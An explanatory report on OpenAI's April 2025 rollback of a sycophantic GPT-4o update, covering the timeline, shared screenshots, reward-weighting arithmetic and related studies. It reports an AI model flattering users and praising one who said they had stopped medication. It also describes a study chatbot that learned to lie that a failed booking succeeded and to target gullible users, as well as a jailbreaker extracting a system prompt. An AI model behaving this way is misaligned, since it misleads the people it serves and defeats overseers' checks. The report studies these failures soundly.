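# The 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and how it was reported as an alignment failure

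## What happened to ChatGPT in late April 2025

In the last week of April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Users posted replies in which the model praised an absurd business plan and congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking medication. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so the change reached many people over a single weekend.

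The technical name for the fault is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. It was not new. María Victoria Carro, who directs research at an AI laboratory of the University of Buenos Aires, told CNN (2025) that "all current models display some degree of sycophantic behavior." The withdrawn version (the "April update" in this report) was so sycophantic that ordinary users noticed without looking for it.

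The episode also brought the word "misaligned" into ordinary complaints about a consumer product. Alignment, in the everyday sense, is the match between a model's trained behaviour and what its developers intend and its users need. By that standard the April update failed. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, says the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them," as Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*.

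Many AI safety researchers also use the word for the larger worry that a system far more capable than GPT-4o might pursue an aim nobody meant to give it, hide this from its testers, and resist being retrained or switched off. The April update did none of that. Users spotted the fault over a weekend, and OpenAI replaced the model in about a day. The two senses are easy to confuse because faulty training could cause either kind of failure, but a flattering chatbot is direct evidence only of the everyday kind.

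In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose internal name and persona was Sydney, threatened users and declared love to a reporter. Sydney was much stranger than GPT-4o, made a better story, and looked more like the machines of science fiction. Which of the two episodes gave the public a more accurate picture of the alignment problem?

### How a model update works

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on 2 May, describes the stages of training. Developers start with a base model that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue any text it receives. They train it further on examples of good answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model responds to prompts, OpenAI rates the responses, and training adjusts the weights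 to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

When the ratings come from people, or from a second model trained to predict people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each rating is a reward signal, a score given to an answer during training. OpenAI combines several reward signals and gives each a weight. They include whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. The weights matter because a model that earns most of its score by pleasing people will learn to please them.

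Each of these scores is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something the developer wants but cannot measure directly. OpenAI can count millions of clicks on the thumbs-up button under ChatGPT's answers, for example, but it cannot count how many people the answers served well. Someone who is told that a poor business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up that evening and lose money on the plan a year later, but only the click is used in training. The April update included a new reward signal built from such clicks, which OpenAI came to think was part of the problem.

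An update is a further round of training. OpenAI's engineers test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model, evaluate the result, and replace the old version while keeping the same name. OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, so "GPT-4o" referred to a series of models. A user who opened ChatGPT on 26 April had no obvious sign that the model had changed since the previous week.

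Developers can also change a chatbot's behaviour more quickly by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. This leaves the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI changed both the weights and the system prompt in April, and early accounts of the episode confused the two.

### From release to rollback

People were complaining about GPT-4o's manner at least a month before the episode. OpenAI had updated the model in late March, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison complained at the time that the release notes were a single post on X. In it, OpenAI promised better handling of detailed instructions and "Fewer emojis". CTV News later reported that one user had noticed in late March that the model's neutral, rather cold manner had changed to that of "a youth pastor trying to act cool with the kids." Vox's *When an AI tells you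 you're perfect* (2025) reports that people had already remarked on that version's excessive flattery.

OpenAI began rolling out the April update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality." The official release note, quoted in BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*, listed better problem-solving in science and mathematics, a change in when the model saves memories about the user, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". OpenAI later said it had not announced the update more actively because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle.

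Altman conceded a problem almost immediately. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) includes the site's original article of 26 April, which reports that he had admitted the model "glazes too much" ("glazing" is slang for heavy flattery) and had promised a fix.

Over the weekend, complaints multiplied on X and Reddit. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Says It’s Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant*, quoted a user who wrote "Oh God, please stop this" after ChatGPT told them they "just said something deep as hell without flinching." A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, collected the titles of posts then near the top of Reddit, including "Is ChatGPT love bombing me?" and "The new 4o is the most misaligned model ever released".

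OpenAI's staff spent those two days watching usage figures and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April they had concluded that the model was not behaving as they expected. That day Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he also saw "some very good parts of it". His reference to more than one update is consistent with the complaints from March. He promised some fixes that day and others during the week.

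OpenAI made its first fix late that night by changing the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, wrote on X that OpenAI had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote, according to VentureBeat (2025). This suggested that a badly worded instruction had caused the problem. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) soon published the old and new texts, which a user known for extracting such prompts had obtained. One possible cause was the old prompt's instruction to "match the user’s vibe". The new prompt told the model to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

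Willison later added a correction saying OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe did not cause the fault, and that the new prompt was a stopgap while the company restored an older model. The Decoder reported an explanation from Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, of why a prompt could not fully fix the problem. Once training has made a model sycophantic, he argued, the tendency is in the weights, and an instruction cannot simply turn it off.

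On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began a full rollback to an earlier version of GPT-4o. The rollback took around 24 hours, partly because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. On Tuesday, Altman wrote that the update was "100% rolled back for free users" and that he hoped the rollback for paying users would be finished later that day.

On Tuesday OpenAI also published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which described the withdrawn update as "overly flattering or agreeable" and admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The post otherwise contained little more than a list of intended remedies. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, found it "relatively thin", although he thought it notable that OpenAI had put anything about the matter on its news site. OpenAI published a fuller account on Friday 2 May, which covered the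 training stages and reward signals and acknowledged that some of its expert testers had felt before launch that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". Willison liked this one much better, and in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) he compared it to a good engineering report on a service outage.

### The replies that users shared

Most people who read about the episode will remember it by a few screenshots. These screenshots differ considerably in what they can prove, and news reports rarely distinguished between them.

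The best-known example is a business plan for selling literal shit on a stick. A Reddit user posted that the new ChatGPT had called the idea genius and advised spending $30,000 on it. In the passage that Willison quoted, the model calls the plan "absolutely brilliant" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift". The $30,000 figure comes from the post's title, not from that passage. The title reads like a joke at the model's expense, and the user's message was almost certainly a test. The prompt was public, so others could try it, but the reply itself comes from the user's post.

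One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped their "meds" and undergone a "spiritual awakening journey", and the model answered, "I am so proud of you." Gerken, in the BBC article *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, traced the exchange to a Reddit account and asked OpenAI about it, but the company declined to comment. Nobody established whether the user had stopped taking anything, so the message may have been sincere or written to provoke such a reply. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) cautiously says that the chatbot "appeared to say" it was proud.

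The message in the other was more alarming. The writer claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, whom they blamed for radio signals coming through the walls. The model replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." This message was a test by @AISafetyMemes, an X account that campaigns about AI risk, and VentureBeat presented it as an "example prompt". It is also one of the few that a journalist tried to reproduce. Del Valle reported in *New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman* that an editor at The Verge entered the same text and received a more measured answer. This shows that not every user would have seen the original reply, but it does not show that the screenshot was false. A chatbot's answers vary between attempts, a user's saved memories and custom instructions can affect them, and OpenAI was altering the system prompt at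 about the same time.

The published reports do not establish whether the user who claimed to be a prophet believed it or was testing the model. Nolan and Del Valle both described a screenshot in which someone said that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model answered, "You’re stepping into something very big". Neither identified the user or reported checking the exchange. Slashdot's *After Reddit Thread on 'ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis', OpenAI Rolls Back GPT4o Update* includes a separate passage from Rolling Stone about an X user who tested the model and "demonstrated how easy it was" to have it validate the statement "Today I realized I am a prophet." One of the Reddit titles in the forum thread, about a model that accepted its user as a prophet "in less than 6 messages", also sounds as if the poster was counting messages as part of a test.

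Other examples were obvious provocations. One user claimed to have steered a runaway trolley away from a toaster and into three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT replied that the choice was not "wrong", only "revealing". Josh Whiton, who describes himself as an AI philosopher, asked in deliberately misspelled English what his IQ might be, and the model estimated 130 to 145.

Sincere, everyday cases attracted less attention, though they may better represent what most users experienced. CTV News found a user who had asked ChatGPT a list of questions about the Beatles and Wings, apparently just wanting answers. ChatGPT's response compared the user to "serious thinkers, good philosophers, and real historians". When the user challenged the praise, ChatGPT replied that all of it was deserved. This exchange, too, is known only from a screenshot.

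The evidence for the fault itself is much stronger than the evidence for any one of these exchanges, because OpenAI confirmed the fault. Its post of 2 May listed "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" among the update's effects, in addition to flattery. The tests are still useful, since the model could not reliably tell a tester from a person in the middle of a psychotic episode, and an ill person might have received the same replies. But they do not show how often the April update endorsed a delusion or a dangerous decision, because people post the most outrageous answers they get, and OpenAI published no figure.

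## How rewarding users' approval trained the model to flatter

OpenAI published two explanations of the fault, three days apart, and in November 2025 The New York Times published a third that drew on interviews with the company's staff. In all three, the cause is training that gave too much weight to what users liked. They differ on what OpenAI changed in April and on how certain anyone can be that the change caused the fault.

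### Three accounts of the cause

In its post of 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and "did not fully account for ...", which produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Users who rate a reply seconds after reading it cannot yet know how they will feel after dozens of compliments. OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future but did not explain how it would measure it.

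In its post of 2 May, OpenAI said the April update had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy". One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, which likely amplified the shift.

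On this account, the clicks explain only part of the flattery. The primary reward signal, which had acted as a safeguard, also weakened. OpenAI did not identify that signal, which might be a model of paid raters' judgements, a score for following the Model Spec, or something else.

The newspaper's account is simpler because it gives only one cause, without hedging. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the teams working on ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room on Monday 28 April, reviewed what had gone into the update and "discovered the culprit". In training the model, the teams "had weighted too heavily the ChatGPT exchanges that users liked". The reporters do not attribute the finding to a named person, so it is probably their summary of several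 conversations. The wording could also describe two different techniques. OpenAI could have turned the clicks into a reward signal, as its May post describes, or trained the model to imitate the chats that users liked.

OpenAI's own posts are also hard to reconcile on whether it had used thumbs data before the April update. In April the company described it as part of its normal practice, writing that it taught its models to apply the Model Spec "by incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback". In May it called the thumbs signal "additional" and presented it as something the April update had introduced. Willison, reading the May post, was surprised that this seemed to be the first time OpenAI had used the clicks in this way, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Both accounts could be true, as OpenAI may have used clicks earlier for some other purpose,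 such as choosing training examples, and added a separate score in April, but it did not clarify this in either post.

### How training turns scores into habits

The word "weight" in these accounts has an exact meaning. Suppose a developer uses several reward signals. Signal number i gives a reply y the score rᵢ(y), and the developer gives that signal the weight wᵢ. The total reward for the reply is the weighted sum:

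R(y) = w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y)

Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards replies with a high total, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the standard solution to that problem. The trained model gives each reply with a probability proportional to

p₀(y) · exp(βR(y))

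Here p₀(y) is the probability of the reply before this round of training, and β measures how hard the training pushes. To compare two replies, divide one expression by the other:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(β × difference in total reward)

So only differences in reward matter, and because the difference sits in an exponent, equal steps in reward multiply the odds by equal factors.

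In an invented example, a user shows the model a poor business plan, and the model can give only an honest reply or a flattering one. Before reinforcement learning, it gives the honest reply nine times out of ten, so the odds are 9 to 1. The strength of training is β = 5. The primary signal scores the honest reply one point above the flattering one and has a weight of 0.8, so the honest reply leads by 0.8. The developer then adds a thumbs signal that scores the flattering reply one point higher and has a weight of 0.3, which reduces the lead to 0.5. Two further changes to the recipe each happen to cut the lead by 0.3.

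| Changes made | Honesty's lead in reward | Odds, honest to flattering | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 491 to 1 | 0.2% |
| One | 0.5 | 110 to 1 | 0.9% |
| Two | 0.2 | 24 to 1 | 3.9% |
| All three | −0.1 | 5.5 to 1 | 15% |

An engineer who tried one change at a time on 500 prompts would see the number of flattering replies rise from one to either four or five, which is easy to miss or to put down to chance. With all three changes, the number would be about 77. The untrained model flattered 10% of the time, and with one or two changes reinforcement learning still reduces that figure, but by less than before. With all three, shown in the last row, the flattering reply earns the higher total reward, so the changes would literally tip the scales, as OpenAI put it, and training makes flattery more common than it was at the start.

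The developer could also have reached the second row by leaving out the thumbs signal and cutting the weight of the primary signal from 0.8 to 0.5. Honesty would again lead by 0.5, and the chatbot would behave in exactly the same way. Adding a signal that rewards flattery can therefore have the same result as weakening the signal that counteracts it, and nobody could tell which had happened by talking to the chatbot.

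The example shows how changes that pass separately can fail together, but it does not estimate what happened at OpenAI. A real model chooses among an enormous number of replies, and real changes may differ in size and may not simply add up. Shapira and colleagues also point out that the formula assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited data and training that reaches the exact optimum, and no deployed system has either.

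The same arithmetic explains how a mild human preference can produce a strong tendency in the model. The Bradley-Terry model, a common way of turning people's choices into scores, makes the difference between two replies' scores equal to the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If raters prefer the agreeable reply by 3 to 2, it scores about 0.4 higher. Training on that score alone at β = 5 then multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6.

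Researchers use the term reward hacking for the general problem of a model scoring well on a proxy while failing at what the proxy stands for. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) groups sycophancy with long-windedness and showy formatting. These surface features went along with high scores in the training data, and they are easier to produce than a better answer.

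### Whether people reward flattery

The best-known evidence of sycophancy in chatbots dates from 2023 and concerns models several generations old. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tested five assistants from three developers and found all of them sycophantic. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 fell by up to 27%.

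The team then looked for a cause in the training data. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from a large Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers had chosen the more helpful reply in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's own beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict the workers' choices from these labels. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (the kind used in place of human raters during RLHF). Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of a win, though not always the best. More truthful replies were also more likely to win. No single feature shifted the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

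A second experiment tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions, comparing its scores for replies that agreed with the mistaken user and replies that corrected them. The agreeing reply beat a bare correction 95% of the time, but the comparison was uneven because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no details. The agreeing reply usually lost to a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still won 45% of the time. This result is more troubling because the truthful reply included an argument. Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

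Optimizing against this preference model had mixed effects on flattery. When the researchers drew up to 32 replies and kept the one with the highest score, the chosen reply was less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, biased feedback on users' work and the repeating of their mistakes both increased. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training had contributed too. These results are closer to OpenAI's May account, in which the outcome depended on how several signals combined, than to a rule that rewarding human approval always produces flattery.

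More recent work makes raters' preference for agreement look weaker than the 2023 paper suggested. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) started from the premise that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They had a language model grade 41,783 exchanges from three collections of human choices on how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's collection, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between answers from two models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathered judgements in five countries. In all three collections, the two replies most often agreed with the user equally. The gaps were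 often largest where the user's claim was valid, and the team concluded that its results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally like agreement.

One of its figures is less reassuring about ChatGPT. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap in favour of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users judging answers on an open platform, so of the three groups they are the most similar to people clicking thumbs-up under ChatGPT's replies. The collections differ in many other ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any model on them, so this is only a hint.

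Shapira and colleagues suggest why such users might be worse judges than hired raters. People tend to prefer replies that match what they already believe, and the person who wrote a question usually shares any mistake in it, while another rater may not. The bias should therefore be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, as happens with every thumbs click in ChatGPT. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this conjecture.

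### When training makes it worse

Shapira and colleagues established a condition under which training increases sycophancy. When a user's prompt reveals a false belief, light training makes the model more sycophantic if, among its possible replies, those that endorse the belief earn a higher average reward than those that correct it. In the worked example, honesty's lead turned negative at exactly that point. The size of the increase also depends on the starting model, because training has very little to amplify in a model that almost never endorses false beliefs.

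When training pushes hard, the average reward can mislead, because the exponential gives enormous weight to the few replies with the highest scores. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model flatters 10% of the time and every honest reply gets a reward of 1. Of the flattering replies, 95% are clumsy and get 0, while the other 5% are very well written and get 3. Flattery's average reward is 0.15, far below that of honesty. With β = 0.5, training cuts flattery from 10% to about 7%. With β = 5, it raises flattery to 99%, nearly all of it the well-written kind. A developer who checked the average scores, or tried a gentle round of training first, would have seen nothing wrong.

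The reward gap depends on the raters' choices. If the reward model reproduces those choices exactly, endorsing replies receive more reward on average than correcting ones precisely when the raters' average log-odds of choosing the endorsing reply are positive. Majority support in most pairs doesn't guarantee this. If 60% of raters choose the endorsing reply in nine pairs out of ten, and only 1% choose it in the tenth, correcting replies still receive more reward on average. Strong disapproval of the worst cases can outweigh a widespread mild preference for agreement, which is one reason it matters whose judgements a company collects.

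Shapira and colleagues checked the condition on several publicly available reward models. They took factual questions, added a wrong belief on the user's part, and generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then drew several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Drawing more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where endorsement scored higher and reduced it on the others, as the condition predicts. So a reward model that scores the truth higher on most prompts can still train a model to agree with users' mistakes on a large minority of them. However, these questions had known answers, while the replies that embarrassed OpenAI mostly praised users' plans, feelings and beliefs about themselves, which can't be checked in the same way.

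Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. The penalty should be just large enough to stop flattery from rising above its level before training. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.1 brings the share of flattering replies back to 10%, still fifty times the 0.2% share before the three changes. Getting back to 0.2% would take a signal that rewards honesty, as OpenAI says its primary signal had been doing. The remedy also needs a reliable way to detect when a reply endorses a false belief, and Shapira and colleagues have not yet tried it in training.

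### A trial run with simulated thumbs

Unlike these studies, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, about five months before the April update. They simulated the users because real ones would have been expensive and, in the situations they chose, ethically questionable. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. A language model played the users and rated each conversation. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations with it, and repeated the cycle. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits thumbs data because it needs only a rating of a single reply, whereas standard RLHF needs a comparison between two.

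The chatbot picked up harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations with simulated users who wanted encouragement for something destructive, it learned to encourage violence and drug use. On political questions, it learned to agree with users however extreme their views. In a third setting, it had to make a booking with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see the failure, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

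Those runs assumed that every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that setting with a mix of users. Most gave sensible feedback, but a minority gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged their harmful habits. This minority's background notes suggested that they were gullible or over-reliant on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else sound advice. Its scores on published tests of sycophancy were no different from the original model's.

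Two precautions helped less than the researchers expected. Adding conventional safety data had little effect, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about the reservation, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

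The experiment used a small model from 2024 and simulated users whose tastes the researchers wrote. In the basic runs, thumbs ratings were the entire reward, whereas OpenAI combined them with other signals. The experiment still shows that thumbs ratings can quickly teach a safety-trained model much worse behavior than flattery. The April update was a milder failure but a far more visible one, because it flattered so many people that Reddit filled with examples in two days. A version that had singled out one user in fifty would have produced far fewer screenshots.

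### The system prompt, memory and newer data

Before OpenAI published its May post, many people suspected the system prompt of causing the flattery, especially its line about matching the user's vibe. The evidence, described by Goldman (2025) in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, came from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing its hidden instructions, once during the April update and again after the rollback, when the line was gone.

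Pliny's comparison is suggestive, but it can't show that the line about vibes caused the flattery, because it covers only the prompt during the episode and the prompt after OpenAI had started repairing it. Blaming the line would require evidence that it was absent in early April, when ChatGPT's manner drew fewer complaints. OpenAI says the new prompt reduced the flattery, but that doesn't show the old prompt caused it, since an instruction can hold back a habit that came from training. As already noted, OpenAI said the phrase was not to blame. The prompt most likely made a sycophantic model somewhat worse.

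Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that instructing a model not to be sycophantic may instead teach it "don’t be sycophantic when it’ll be obvious". An example is the booking experiment, where the veto led the model to replace a crude lie with a subtle nudge.

Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, is a stronger candidate. Willison had been suspicious of the feature from the start. In the May post, OpenAI conceded that memory can make sycophancy worse "in some cases" but said it had no evidence of a broad effect.

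Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since measured something similar. They gave 14 models prompts designed to elicit undeserved agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model related to the one OpenAI rolled back. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. When 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated technical conversation separated the profile from the question, the profile's effect fell to 3.87 points.

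The users in that study were synthetic, and the team describes it as a stress test, not an estimate of what memory does in everyday use. Still, it shows that personal information can make a model more sycophantic without any change to its weights. Williams and colleagues had also pointed out that ChatGPT's memory could supply the kind of cue their chatbot used to recognise susceptible users. But memory on its own cannot easily explain why complaints surged when OpenAI changed the model and subsided when it reversed the change. Memory would have to have interacted with something new in the April update, and the release note did mention a change in when the model saved memories.

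OpenAI did not explain the role of "fresher data". The company said its changes together weakened a reward signal, but it is hard to see how newer text could do that. Newer data could more plausibly alter the model's starting habits, the p₀ of the formula. If it had also cut the starting odds against flattery in the worked example from 9 to 1 to 4 to 1, the last row of the table would show about 29% flattering replies instead of 15%. A change that looks small before reinforcement learning can matter a good deal once the reward no longer pushes against flattery.

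Flattery can also enter training without user feedback. Developers often have a language model score replies against a written marking scheme. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 attractive-sounding values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and asked a model to write a scheme for each. Although the request did not mention sycophancy, the scheme for supportiveness gave credit to replies that "validate their views" and marked down those that challenged the user. The team then trained a small Llama model on schemes that emphasised each value and, separately, on schemes that emphasised its opposite. Inappropriate agreement was 39.88% when the schemes emphasised the values and 36.93% when they emphasised the opposites.

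The gap is only 2.95 points, and the team picked the values because they seemed likely to produce one. Twenty values drawn at random moved the rate in both directions. But OpenAI's reward signals include whether a reply is helpful and whether it follows the Model Spec, and the company does not say who or what does the scoring. An overgenerous marking scheme may therefore have contributed, though none of the three accounts mentions this.

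### What OpenAI has not published

Neither of OpenAI's posts contains a number that bears on the cause. The company did not publish the weights of its reward signals before or after the update, or say how many clicks it used and from whom. It gave no sycophancy score for the April update or any earlier version. It also did not report an ablation, the usual way to find which change caused a fault in machine learning, in which developers retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and see when the fault disappears. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined the components of the update, but not how they did it or what they measured.

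Even a full set of ablations might not identify a single cause. In the worked example, removing any one of the three changes reduces flattery from 15% to about 4%. Each change therefore seems to account for more than 11 of the 15 points, and the three shares add up to more than twice the total. An engineer who removed the thumbs signal first would find most of the problem gone and could honestly report having found the cause, but so could a colleague who started with one of the other changes. The newspaper, which blamed a single change, and OpenAI, which blamed an unlucky combination, may therefore be describing the same result.

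An account in which several good changes combined badly reflects better on OpenAI than one in which the company gave too much weight to users' approval. But OpenAI wrote its May post only four days after the rollback began, when "early assessment" was probably an accurate description, while the reporters had seven months and many more witnesses.

There is good evidence that the fault lay mainly in training, because OpenAI says so and had to replace the model to remove it. Rewarding users' approval very likely contributed, since it is the one factor common to all three accounts, and experiments with simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings show that it can cause flattery and worse behavior. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much it contributed. Users were already complaining of flattery in the March version, a month before they received the model trained with the additional signal, which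 is a reason to doubt that it was the only cause.

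## How the update passed review and what the rollback restored

Before releasing the April update to everyone, OpenAI checked it with offline evaluations, hands-on testing by its own experts, safety evaluations, and an A/B test on a small share of users, according to its post of 2 May. Only the expert testers noticed anything wrong, and the company overruled them.

### What the four checks measured

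Before release, OpenAI tested its models on fixed sets of questions, called offline evaluations. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful a model would be. The April update's scores "generally looked good", including those for behaviour, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as the model's mirroring of users and users' emotional reliance on it, but had not yet turned that work into a release test.

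OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, which was strange because its Model Spec has "an entire section" against it, as Steven Adler told Fortune (2025). Anthropic had developed a test in 2022, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts were astounded to learn that OpenAI still had none.

A sycophancy test might not have caught the fault. In a passage that Willison quotes, the researcher Sam Bowman says that researchers in 2022 called a model sycophantic if it answered subjective questions in a way that flattered the user's stated beliefs. A model can avoid this and still call a silly business plan genius. Published sycophancy tests also failed to detect the harmful behaviour of the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained.

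OpenAI's staff also spend a lot of time talking to each new model before launch, which they call a "vibe check". The testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well, and they judge whether the model feels helpful, respectful and consistent with the Spec. Some said the April update felt "slightly off", but according to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, partly because some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style.

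Later research suggests that tone is a poor guide to the harm. Psychologist Cinoo Lee co-wrote a study of sycophantic chatbots that *Science* published in March 2026. Her team made the delivery of the chatbot's replies more neutral while keeping the content the same, and "it made no difference" to the results, she said in WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users, says new study* (2026). The results depended on what the chatbot told people about their own actions. A tester who objected only to the gushing style could have asked for a calmer one and left the rest of the problem in place.

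Safety evaluations could block a launch, but most tested for direct harm by a malicious user. They also covered the model's answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress. It tested for severe dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, only in models that might be at the frontier.

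OpenAI did not publish the April update's safety results, but the update presumably passed, since OpenAI ran its safety checks before trying a model on users. These checks were unlikely to find the fault, because someone who announces that they have stopped taking their medication is not malicious and may not even be asking a question.

The A/B test compared thumbs ratings, choices between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Users in the trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI has not said how many took part, how long the trial lasted, or how much better the update did.

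The A/B test was the least able of the four checks to expose this fault because it counted thumbs-up clicks, which the update's training had also rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would therefore do well on the test. Testing ten times as many users would have made the result more precise without correcting this bias.

The Science study shows that users can prefer a chatbot that doesn't benefit them. Participants trusted and preferred a chatbot that justified their convictions, yet a single conversation with a sycophantic model made them up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. Averages can also obscure the worst cases. If 98 users in 100 enjoy a little extra praise and the other two enjoy being encouraged in a delusion, all of the A/B test's measures could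 improve.

### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

OpenAI described the decision as a choice between positive test results and "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose the test results and admitted a week later that this was "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different recipe, and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then tested these on users, and the standout was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did its vibe check. One member said the team had found that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language, but OpenAI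 released it anyway.

OpenAI's account and the reporters' account agree on the main points. The figures looked good, the testers were uneasy, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it gave the figures more weight than the testers' concerns. These points are well supported, because OpenAI admitted them even though they were embarrassing, and employees independently told reporters the same thing.

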